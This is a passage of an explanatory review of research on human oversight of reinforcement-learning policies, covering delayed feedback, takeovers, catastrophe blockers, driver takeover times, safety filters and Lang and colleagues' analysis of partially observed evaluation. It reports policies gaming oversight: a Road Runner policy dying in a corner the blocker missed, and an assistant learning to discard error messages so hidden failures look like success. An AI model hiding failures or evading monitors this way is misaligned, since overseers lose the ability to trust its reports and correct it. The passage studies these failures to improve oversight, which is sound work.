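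More feedback wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the same direction each time. Widening the distribution to cover 0.2 to 2 seconds would include the drift, but it would also spread each signal over 18 actions, with under 6% of the credit for each. The reward model would then need many more signals to identify the right action. A formula that depends only on elapsed time can't distinguish a quick judgement of a recent action from a slow judgement of an earlier one. It also doesn't account for what a slow response may indicate about how hard the judgement was.

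Knox and Stone left open what to do when behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results come late. Both happen at the online shop. A week after the assistant makes a faulty edit, that edit may charge a customer twice, and by then the assistant has taken thousands more actions.

### When feedback is irregular or stops

People also miss things and get bored. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that in several TAMER studies, people gave plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. In one of these studies, the researchers made the policy perform worse whenever people gave less feedback. This drew more feedback but produced a worse policy.

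An evaluator's silence may mean that she has left or that she is satisfied. Li and colleagues describe another method, which assumes that people praise a correct action less and less as the policy learns to choose it reliably. Under that assumption, falling praise is a sign of progress.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, tested delayed, irregular and interrupted feedback together. Their method learns two separate scores for each action. H predicts the human signal, as in TAMER, and Q estimates the total reward that the task itself will eventually pay, such as a point for reaching the exit of a maze. The policy takes the action with the highest value of

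α_q Q + α_h H

The weight α_h starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.01% with every action, so it falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 actions. Human feedback guides the policy early on, and the task's own reward gradually takes over.

In the main tests, a program gave the feedback instead of a person. The task was an 8-by-8 grid maze, and the program gave +1 when the policy moved closer to the exit and −1 otherwise. The feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The learning algorithm incorrectly assigned equal probability to these three delays. The researchers averaged results over 30 runs.

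| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| No delay | Simply adding the feedback to the task's reward helped |
| Delay | Simply adding it no longer helped, while *DQN-TAMER* still learned faster |
| Less frequent feedback | Every method learned more slowly, and *Deep TAMER* did especially badly |
| Feedback stopped after 30 attempts | *Deep TAMER* stagnated, while *DQN-TAMER* kept improving |

The wrong assumption about delay did little harm, but it was only slightly wrong. The algorithm had the right range of delays, and the simulated evaluator took no longer to respond when a move was hard to judge. The method also kept working after feedback stopped only because the maze had its own reward, which tasks that call for human feedback often lack.

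The researchers also trained a small robot car using a real person's facial expressions, captured by a camera, as feedback. Software scored a happy face as +1 and an unhappy one as −1. It misread about 15% of expressions, but the car still learned to get through a physical maze. This was a demonstration rather than a controlled comparison.

### Ten minutes of live feedback from 50 people

Most early studies of live feedback had fewer than ten participants, who often included the researchers. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) recruited 50 adults with no training in the method. Each participant watched a policy and rated it by moving a mouse pointer up or down a scale, which gave the software a score at every step instead of an occasional click.

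The three tasks were a bowling game, a search for treasure in a maze that the policy could only partly see, and a game of hide-and-seek in which the policy chased a programmed opponent. Scores came in continuously, so the researchers assumed a constant delay. They estimated it from trials in which they acted as evaluators, and shifted every score two seconds earlier in bowling and one second earlier in the other tasks. They then added the scores to the task's own reward.

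While a participant gave feedback, a neural network learned to predict her scores. After ten minutes she stopped, and the network supplied the scores for another ten minutes. The network is a reward model, so its predictions can become less accurate as the policy changes. Zhang and colleagues inspected its predictions on a few new trajectories, which shows that it can generalize but not how often it fails.

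With human feedback, the success rate in the two maze tasks was up to 30% higher than with the same learning algorithm alone. The policies trained with feedback also reached that algorithm's final performance in half the training time. In bowling, feedback made little difference.

Before the training sessions, participants took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed, predicting movement and rotating shapes in their heads. Those with higher scores trained better policies, and the two tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes were the best predictors. The relationship was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but its strength is unclear because the paper gives a correlation coefficient of 7.522, which can't be right since the maximum is 1.

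In hide-and-seek, people with faster reactions trained better policies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that faster reactions aligned the scores better with the behaviour being judged. A fixed correction of one second works for someone who takes one second to respond, but if another participant takes 1.5 seconds, each of her scores is matched to behaviour half a second after what she was judging. Measuring each person's usual delay might reduce this disadvantage, but it wouldn't correct for moment-to-moment variation.

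Ji and Chen (2025) reused the data from these 50 people in *Pref-GUIDE* and found that the same person often gave very different scores to similar-looking behaviour. They suspect that people's standards change, so that they praise wandering around the maze at first but criticise it later, when the policy should be heading for the treasure. Lapses of attention or a wrong assumption about the feedback delay could produce the same pattern.

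Their remedy is to turn scores into preference comparisons. They take ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and compare every pair, making 45 comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, the pair counts as a tie. They then train a reward model on the comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. If a participant becomes stricter over ten minutes, the change mostly cancels out, because two scores given within five seconds of each other reflect nearly the same standard. In a second version, all the participants' reward models vote on each pair, which reduces the influence of any one careless person.

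Ji and Chen report that the first version beat direct prediction of scores when the feedback was good, and that voting worked well across participants. In the harder tasks, voting beat a detailed reward written by experts. The method still depends on correcting for the delay. The scores in a window are half a second apart, so an error of half a second in the correction matches each score with the neighbouring piece of behaviour and can reverse a comparison.

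### Learning from late takeovers

With robots and vehicles, an overseer can take the controls instead of pressing a key, and the policy then learns by imitating her. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) point out in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that the policy learns the wrong behavior from a late takeover. If she grabs the wheel just before the car would hit a tree, the policy learns how to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not how to stay on the road.

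The researchers assume that the overseer adds up the policy's recent errors and takes over when the total passes her tolerance, α. Her α is low if she is attentive, and higher if she is distracted or trusts the policy to recover by itself. After each takeover, the researchers ask how much error she had tolerated, though they could also ask after collecting all the data.

Her answers determine which stretches of driving the method can compare. Suppose she took over during one stretch with a tolerance of 5, and let another pass with a tolerance of 3. The errors in the first totaled more than 5 and those in the second no more than 3, so the first was worse. If the tolerances were swapped, the totals would be "more than 3" and "no more than 5", which doesn't show which stretch was worse. From the usable pairs, the method learns a penalty for each action, again through the Bradley–Terry formula.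 It then trains the policy both to copy the overseer and to avoid actions with high penalties, including those long before she stepped in.

This lets the delay vary with the situation, which a fixed distribution can't do. But it relies on the overseer knowing how late she was, and she can't report a mistake she never noticed. Zhu and colleagues report fewer crashes in simulated driving and simulated humanoid control than with methods that ignore the delay.

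*OHP-RL* (2026) also tries to learn more from takeovers, by treating them as evidence of what a person prefers as well as examples to copy. This reduced the need for intervention in three tasks with a real robot arm, though learning was harder in longer tasks. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the need to watch constantly limits how long and how widely people can train robots this way, and propose a system that makes corrections without a person.

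Better use of late feedback can improve a policy's future actions, but it can't undo what has already happened. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, human experts sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. They would have had to stop the action before it took effect.

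## Can a person stop a harmful action in time?

An overseer can prevent harm only if the system holds each action back until she has had a chance to reject it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether policies overseen this way could learn three Atari games by trial and error without causing a single catastrophe. A catastrophe here means anything the overseer would find unacceptable even at the start of training. A car learning to drive, for example, may go too slowly but must never hit a pedestrian.

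Losing a video game harms nobody, so the researchers forbade one outcome in each game. In Pong, the policy must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens, it must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player, it must not lose a life on the first level.

### From a person's decisions to an automatic blocker

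For the first 4.5 hours, an overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game and saw each action the policy proposed. Two of the researchers took this role. If the overseer blocked an action, a safe one replaced it, which prevented the catastrophe. The policy also received a penalty instead of its usual reward, which trained it to propose such actions less often.

The software recorded all of the overseer's decisions, and the researchers trained a neural network, the "blocker", to imitate them. The blocker scores each proposed action from 0 to 1, with higher scores for actions that resemble those the overseer blocked, and it blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A low threshold lets few catastrophes through but also blocks many harmless actions, and the policy can't learn if it can hardly move. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising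 it until the policy can learn the game.

The blocker then replaced the overseer, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | What replaced a blocked action | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The policy had to choose again | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

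Without oversight, policies caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, the blocker reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. The Pong blocker also worked on policies it was not trained on. One of these had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the blocker still stopped it every time.

### Why penalties alone failed

Saunders and colleagues also tried having an overseer block all catastrophes only at the beginning, as before, and then letting the policy cause them and receive the penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward the policy could earn in a whole game, so it could never gain overall by causing a catastrophe. Catastrophes became much rarer in all three games, but they never seemed to stop completely.

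In Pong, the policy kept forgetting to avoid the bottom of the screen. Once it stayed away, it no longer received penalties there, and training on other situations gradually changed the network. The researchers measured this forgetting by counting how often a policy that had mastered Pong still proposed a forbidden action while the blocker was on.

| Is the policy still training? | How it chooses actions | Forbidden attempts per game |
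|---|---|---|
| Yes | Partly at random | 0.012 |
| Yes | Always the likeliest action | 0.079 |
| No | Partly at random | 0.003 |
| No | Always the likeliest action | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while training continued. During training, the probability that the policy would take a forbidden action varied from one in a billion to three in ten. A policy with a long safe record could become dangerous again after more training, so the blocker had to stay on.

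### How a policy got past the blocker

Policies that learn to play Road Runner often learn to die at a moment that makes the game repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. Dying therefore raises the policy's score, even though the researchers had forbidden it.

An early version of the blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the policy learned another version of it, running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The blocker failed to detect the danger, probably because that position looks different from the rest of the level. The death rate rose almost to that of a policy with no oversight.

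This resembles over-optimizing a reward model, because training reinforces any behaviour that earns points without triggering a block. Frames from early play could not have shown this weakness if the policy had not yet visited the corner.

Mistakes in the labels also raised the death rate. The researchers spent 20 minutes reviewing the 20,000 frames used to train the blocker and correcting the labels, then trained it again. This cut the rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001. The overseer had made her original decisions while the game was running, so a short review without that pressure was well worth the time.

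Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to train a blocker with less human time. Their policy learned to predict the results of its actions and used those predictions to plan. In one task, it had to cross a small island without entering the water. After a person had overseen 1,000 steps, the blocker caught every unsafe action in a separate test, although about one in five of its blocks was unnecessary. This perfect test score did not guarantee that the blocker would catch everything later. The policy still entered the water 22 times during training, compared with 157 times for an ordinary reinforcement learning policy with a blocker.

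### What it costs to collect rare failures

The blocker needs examples of catastrophes, and the overseer has to look through many harmless actions to find them. Saunders and colleagues estimate her total time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time she needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes that the blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The total is 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

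The figure was this low because the untrained policy kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames, it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ had risen to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from a policy like that would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is 111 days of nonstop watching or 333 eight-hour working days. Examples of failure take longer to collect from a safer policy, even though its remaining failures may be just as harmful.

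Oversight also takes more of a person's time when a policy is slow to reach the dangerous part of a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a policy might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that overseeing it would take a person at least a year. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years of continuous work.

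For the online shop, suppose one in 10,000 of the coding assistant's commands is harmful and the engineer needs five seconds to judge each command, which is a short time for a database command. Collecting 120 harmful examples would take her 5 × 10,000 × 120 = 6 million seconds, or about 1,667 hours, which is roughly ten months of full-time work.

Checking that a blocker is reliable can take even more examples than training it. If it catches all 120 catastrophes in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, because a blocker that misses 2.5% has about a 5% chance of passing such a test. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, the blocker would have to catch about 3,000 catastrophes without a miss. Collecting that many in Pong would take 111 hours, even with the untrained policy. This calculation also assumes that later catastrophes will resemble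 those in the test, which was not true in Road Runner.

Making dangerous situations more common while the overseer is watching can reduce the time an overseer needs. In Space Invaders, the policy responded to the first blocks by staying at the left edge of the screen, so it rarely had a chance to shoot the other barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that labelling enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the player in the middle or on the right. They also suggest that the system call the overseer only when the policy nears a dangerous or unfamiliar situation, although such a system would have to recognize every new kind of catastrophe.

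### Harm that can be averted at the last moment

All three forbidden outcomes were what Saunders and colleagues call "locally avoidable", meaning that a different action just before the catastrophe is enough to prevent it. In Pong, even an overseer who doesn't play well can move the paddle up when it nears the bottom of the screen.

In Pong, by contrast, an overseer often can't prevent the loss of a point by reacting quickly. By the time the ball is about to pass the paddle, the paddle may be unable to reach it in time, and the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent the loss, the overseer would have to recognize that mistake while the position still looked harmless.

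The online shop faces both kinds of harm. The engineer can stop a wrong deletion by rejecting the command, but when a faulty edit made a week ago charges a customer twice, she has no new command to reject.

For moving machines, the last chance to prevent harm can come well before a collision. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used a simulated car that travels at one metre per second and turns by at most 1.25 radians per second. Its tightest turn therefore follows a circle with a radius of 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 metres. Suppose it heads straight for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. To miss the obstacle, it must start turning when its distance from the centre is at least

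√((0.8 + 0.5)² − 0.8²) ≈ 1.02 metres

Once the car is less than 0.52 metres from the obstacle's edge, about half a second before impact, no action can prevent the crash. An overseer who needs 0.8 seconds to respond would therefore have to recognize the danger when the car is 1.3 metres from the edge.

### How far does a car travel before the driver takes over?

Researchers have measured human response times extensively in automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. In these studies, the car was driving itself when an alert sounded or something happened on the road, and researchers timed how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button.

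Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to act across 520 experimental conditions. The average was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.61 seconds when drivers were holding a device such as a phone. Multiplying these times by the car's speed gives the distance it travels before the driver acts.

| Average takeover time | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 seconds (high urgency) | 31 m | 63 m | 81 m |
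| 2.72 seconds (all conditions) | 38 m | 76 m | 98 m |
| 3.61 seconds (holding a device) | 50 m | 100 m | 130 m |

After that, the car needs another 55 metres to stop from 100 km/h, if braking reduces its speed by 7 metres per second every second. An average driver would therefore need about 131 metres from the alert to a standstill.

Drivers' average takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across conditions, partly because some drivers were given more time than others. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody needed to hurry. Within individual studies, drivers took over about a second faster on their second attempt. Those holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer than those who weren't. Drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster after an alert with sound than after one they could only see, though few studies compared the two.

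These figures probably make human intervention look easier than it is. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and most of the others used simulators. In most conditions, the automation also alerted drivers, so they did not have to notice the problem themselves. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) adds that participants knew they were in an experiment, and that the averages hide people who took much longer. Those slow responses matter most, because crashes happen in the rare cases where the driver takes too long. The meta-analysis also measured when drivers took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

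According to earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss, less than seven seconds of warning is too short for a fully distracted driver, and ten seconds is adequate. A car at 100 km/h travels 194 metres in seven seconds and 278 metres in ten, so the automation would have to detect a problem at those distances to give that much warning.

Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down so that a person had time to intervene. Software can often allow this time by holding a command until a person answers, as permission prompts do, but a car on a motorway can't stop and wait for its driver to decide.

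### Giving the overseer more warning

If people can't respond faster, the system can try to show them the danger earlier. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a system that displays the path a policy is likely to follow over its next steps. An overseer who sees a car's predicted path leave the road can take over while the car is still safely on it. The prediction assumes that the policy will repeat its current action, so it can be wrong if the policy is about to correct itself.

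The method also gets more training data from each takeover. If the overseer steers left, it assumes that she would also prefer steering left to the policy's action at each of the next L predicted positions. The policy can then learn about dangerous positions without anyone having to enter them. The method misses many of these positions if L is too small, but if L is too large, it applies her correction where it no longer makes sense, such as steering left after the car has already passed the obstacle. Cai and colleagues report that the method reduced the number of human demonstrations and the effort of monitoring in simulated driving and robot tasks, although someone still has to watch the display.

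Nakamura and colleagues automated the foresight itself. One of their tasks was to make a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. If the arm pulls the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, even though none have fallen yet. Their method gives each situation s a safety value:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)}

Here ℓ(s) is positive if the situation is acceptable now and negative if a failure has happened. The maximum is over the available actions, and s′ is the situation that follows each one. Suppose ℓ is 1 for a full bag and −1 for spilled sweets. Just after a hard pull, the bag is still full, so ℓ is 1. But every available action leads to a spill, so the best next value is −1, which makes V −1 too. Before the pull, lifting gently would keep V at 1. The robot follows its usual policy while V is positive and switches to the safest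 available action when V reaches the boundary.

To calculate these values, the method uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe after each action. The robot can then explore bad outcomes in the model's predictions without spilling more sweets. The method reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a policy that imitated people and had no filter. When a person controlled the arm remotely, the filter also corrected movements that would have caused a spill.

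With this approach, people don't need to react quickly, because they can label recorded images of safe and failed situations at their own pace. The world model still needs varied recordings to predict what actions will do, and the filter still needs labelled failures to identify what to avoid. Examples of serious accidents are harder to collect than images of spilled sweets.

*AnySafe* (2025) reduces part of this work by letting a user specify a new kind of failure with an image while the robot is in use. The filter still depends on its world model, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. In one simulation in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the training recordings did not show the robot entering a dangerous area. When it approached that area, the model predicted that the robot would suddenly jump to a safe place, so the prediction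 did not trigger the filter.

Making the filter stricter has a drawback, as it did with the Atari blocker's threshold. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a filter adjusted to accept very few failures will also refuse safe actions. When the filter's internal representation leaves out safety information, the filter can fail to tell a safe situation from a dangerous one.

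### Robots that take over from the overseer

Recent systems for training robot arms have reduced how often a person has to take control. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to detect when a robot was not making progress and return it to a more promising position. Across five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, people controlled 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% under an earlier method. The average success rate rose from 81% to 88%.

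The system uses a risk score to decide when to intervene. It estimates the robot's progress from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end, adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate, and multiplies the total by the share of the task that remains. If the robot should gain 0.02 per step but has made no progress for three steps, the shortfall is 0.06, ignoring a discount for older steps. The risk score is then 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042 at a progress of 0.3 and 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006 at 0.9.

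This works for a robot that is stuck, but an action that damages something while moving the task forward would not raise the score unless the progress estimate also registered the damage. The system learned from recordings of successes and failures, so it is less reliable in situations those recordings do not cover. Deng and colleagues say people are still important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

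A later version, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), reduced human control to 0.77% of training steps, with an average success rate of 89.67%. A scheduler chooses between the learning policy and two kinds of automatic help. One steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other follows a structured plan for the task. The scheduler learns which option works best, and the system regularly lets the policy act without automatic help to measure how much the policy has improved. As the policy got better at moving a ring, its share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

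The success rate fell to zero in both tasks where the researchers removed the structured plan. A demonstration alone was not always enough. In one trial, an earlier system that relied on a single demonstration missed the ring, returned the arm to the demonstrated path and carried on with an empty gripper. The newer system opened the gripper and tried again. Automatic correction is therefore easiest when people already know how to do the task and can describe its steps.

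These systems can correct routine mistakes without slowing the robot to human speed. However, the 0.77% counts only the steps that a person controlled, not the time she had to spend watching so that she was ready to take over. In the ring task, a person controlled the arm for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds of the 131 minutes of training. Most human takeovers across the five tasks came early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states.

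## What happens when evaluators cannot see everything the policy did?

An overseer watching Pong can see the whole screen, even if she reacts too late. The engineer at the online shop sees only the code changes, a summary and perhaps a log, so having more time won't help her find anything the coding assistant did that none of these record.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when a policy is trained on the judgements of an evaluator who sees only part of what it does. She has unlimited time and makes only the random errors that the Bradley–Terry formula allows for. Earlier theory had assumed that she also sees everything the policy does. Lang and colleagues found that without this assumption, training favours policies that look good to her, and these may hide failures or waste effort proving that they succeeded.

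### Why training rewards appearances

Let s be a trajectory and G(s) its return, the total reward that a fully informed judge would give it. The evaluator sees only O(s), the observations that the trajectory produces, such as the lines of a log. Several trajectories can produce the same log, so she has to guess which one happened. Her belief B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability she gives to each possible trajectory s′ after reading the log. She values the log at the average return under that belief:

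G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′

If an evaluator thinks a log is equally likely to come from a trajectory with a return of 1 or one with a return of −5, she values it at −2, whichever trajectory actually produced it. When she compares two logs, her choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with these expected returns in place of the true ones.

Standard training fits the same formula but assumes that she saw both trajectories in full. Suppose she chooses a log she values at −2 over one she values at −4 in 88% of comparisons. The score difference that best fits this rate is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, the difference between her two valuations. With unlimited comparisons, training recovers every score difference this way, so the reward model learns G_obs, apart from an added constant. Reinforcement learning then maximizes J_obs, the policy's average G_obs,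 although the developers wanted it to maximize J, the policy's average G.

G corresponds to the intended reward and G_obs to human approval. In this theory, the reward model predicts human approval perfectly. Training a policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, leads to the same result.

The derivation assumes that a given trajectory always produces the same observations, and that these depend only on what happened, not on what the policy tells the evaluator about it. But the engineer also reads the assistant's summary, which gives the assistant another way to influence her belief.

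### What does a silent log mean?

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer and the evaluator sees only the log. The assistant first installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, which is software for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5.

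The assistant can install CUDA with normal logging, which shows success or failure, or it can add an instruction that discards error messages. Discarding the message after a failure lowers the reward by a further r, because the user dislikes hidden failures. The figures below use r = 1.

The log mentions only the drivers whether the assistant stopped after them or hid a later failure. Let h be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when she sees this log. The log is worth 1 if the assistant stopped and 1 − 5 − 1 = −5 if it hid a failure, so she values it at 1 − 6h. A failure she can see is worth −4, so she rates the log that mentions only the drivers above a visible failure when h is below 5/6, or about 83%.

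| Chance that CUDA installs | What the assistant does after the drivers | True average return | Apparent return if h = 0.5 | Apparent return if h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Installs with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Installs and discards errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Installs with normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
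| 10% | Installs and discards errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When the installation has an even chance of success, an evaluator who is undecided about silent logs trains the assistant to discard errors. If she is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, the assistant learns to use normal logging, which is also the best policy. For any penalty r, the assistant learns normal logging once h, her probability that silence means a hidden failure, exceeds 5/(5 + r). If the user minded hidden failures more, with r = 5, any probability above 50% would be enough.

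Suspicion doesn't help when the installation has only a 10% chance of success. The assistant should then stop after installing the drivers, but a suspicious evaluator would take a log with no installation messages as a sign of a hidden failure. The assistant therefore learns to attempt the installation with normal logging, even though it will probably fail, so that the evaluator can see it hid nothing. An undecided evaluator trains the assistant to attempt the installation and discard error messages.

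The assistant does not stop at any value of h. Stopping always leaves a log with no success or error message. Installing and discarding errors leaves the same log if the installation fails and a visible success otherwise, so it never looks worse than stopping and sometimes looks better.

These mistakes would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly which policy she was judging and reasoned perfectly. Suppose she knows that the assistant always tries to install CUDA and discards errors. She then scores every silent log as a failure, at −5, and every reported success at 11. If success and failure are equally likely, her scores average 3, which is the true value. But training keeps changing the policy, and she would need the same knowledge of each new version.

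### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can be wrong in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define two errors for each trajectory:

Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

If h is 0.5, a hidden failure is worth −5 but looks like −2, so evaluators overestimate it by 3. At even odds, this happens in half of the trajectories, so the policy that discards errors has an average overestimation error of 1.5.

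A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if the evaluator overestimates it more on average and its J_obs is higher. It appears better than it is, and training rewards it for this. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. The assistant may just have learned that adding a certain instruction to a command leads to higher scores.

A policy shows *overjustification* relative to a reference policy if the evaluator underestimates it less but its true return is lower. It gives the evaluator a more accurate picture, but gives up too much return to do so. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report on last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

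The paper's main theorem compares a policy that looks best to evaluators with one that is truly best. If neither policy is best on both measures, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the other.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any trajectory, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

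average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

Evaluators' overestimation of a policy minus their underestimation of it equals J_obs − J, the amount by which the policy looks better than it is. The policy that looks best to evaluators has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation together with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower J is called overjustification.

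Under the theorem, training can still succeed despite partial observability. For example, the assistant learned the best policy at even odds with h at 0.9. An evaluator can also overestimate a policy that is still the best one available, or underestimate one that is a poor choice anyway.

A second example shows overjustification more clearly. The assistant has installed Python, a programming language, and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success has a value of 5, failure has a value of -1, and each is equally likely. The default setting logs only errors, so a successful installation adds nothing to the log. A "verbose" setting also reports success, but in detail that the user doesn't want, which lowers the value by 1. The default setting is best, with an average value of 2.0, compared with 1.5 for verbose and 0 for doing nothing.

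An evaluator who is 90% confident that silence means success values a silent log at 4.5, and the assistant learns to do nothing. If she is 10% confident, she values it at 0.5, and the assistant learns to use the verbose setting. The learned behavior changes at 30% confidence. The assistant never learns to use the default setting, because its successes look the same as doing nothing and its failures are visible.

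The policy that does nothing meets both formal definitions. The evaluator overestimates it, and she no longer underestimates any quiet successes because there are none. It therefore counts as overjustification even though the assistant made no effort to justify its behavior, so the formal category is broader than its name suggests.

Lang and colleagues show that sometimes no rule evaluators could use to choose between observations will lead to the right policy. In the kind of example they use, a good result and a bad one look identical, and a mediocre result looks different. The action that aims for the good result occasionally produces the mediocre one, while the action that aims for the bad result always produces it. If evaluators favour the observation that the good and bad results share, training selects the bad action, because it produces that observation every time. If they favour the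 mediocre result, training selects for that instead.

### Can developers correct for the evaluator's belief?

Standard training goes wrong because it treats an evaluator's judgment of a log as a judgment of the full trajectory, parts of which she may not have seen. If developers knew how likely she thought each possible trajectory was given the log, they could instead look for returns whose averages, weighted by those probabilities, explain her choices. Whether this recovers the true returns depends on what else the logs show.

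In the NumPy example, knowing the evaluator's beliefs lets the developers work out the value of success. A silent log after Python is installed could mean that the assistant stopped or that NumPy installed quietly. But the assistant can also stop before installing anything, or try to install NumPy without Python and fail, and each of these leaves a distinctive log. The evaluator's ratings of these two logs show that failing is worth 1 less than stopping. The log also shows when NumPy fails to install after Python is in place, so adding 1 to the value of that failure gives the value of stopping after installing Python. If the evaluator rates a silent log 4.5 higher than stopping there, and the developers know that she gives a 90% probability to a quiet success, then success must be worth 4.5 ÷ 0.9 = 5 more than stopping.

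In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant used the instruction that discards errors. Suppose the evaluator considers both equally likely. Her choices then depend only on the average reward for the two kinds of success, which is 10. Rewards of 10 and 10 fit her choices, but so do −990 for success with normal logging and 1,010 for success while discarding errors. A policy trained on the second pair would always discard errors. More comparisons can't rule out that pair, because no log shows which kind of success occurred.

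Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change to the returns that meets two conditions. The change must average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation, so that she would make the same choices. It must also be possible to produce it by changing the rewards of individual situations, since a return is a sum of such rewards. In the notation of linear algebra, the ambiguity is

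ker B ∩ im Γ

where B turns returns into the evaluator's valuations and Γ turns rewards into returns. If zero is the only change that meets both conditions, her choices determine the returns up to an added constant. Otherwise, training has no basis for picking the true returns from among the alternatives. Some of those alternatives can lead to even worse policies than standard training does.

The researchers tested the correction on small simulations of both examples. They set r = 1 and used a program that gave the exact choice probabilities of an evaluator with a known belief.

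| Task | Evaluator's view of a silent log | Standard training | Training that models her belief | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Discards errors | Discards errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% chance | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Normal logging | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% chance | 90% sure of a quiet success | Stops | Default setting | Default setting |
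| NumPy, 50% chance | 10% sure of a quiet success | Verbose setting | Default setting | Default setting |

Modelling the belief led to the best policy in three of the four cases. The failure was in one of the two CUDA cases and came from an ambiguity that both share, so Lang and colleagues attribute the other's good result to luck. They also varied the evaluator's belief and the size of the penalty under standard training. The policy switched exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and did so with four exceptions in the NumPy example. These results confirm the mathematics, but they don't show how real evaluators interpret logs.

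In another case in the table, the evaluator would reject the corrected policy. With a 10% chance of success, stopping after the drivers is worth 1, but a suspicious evaluator values the silent log at −4.4. If developers checked the result by asking her again, they would conclude that the correction had made the assistant worse.

### What if the assumed belief is slightly wrong?

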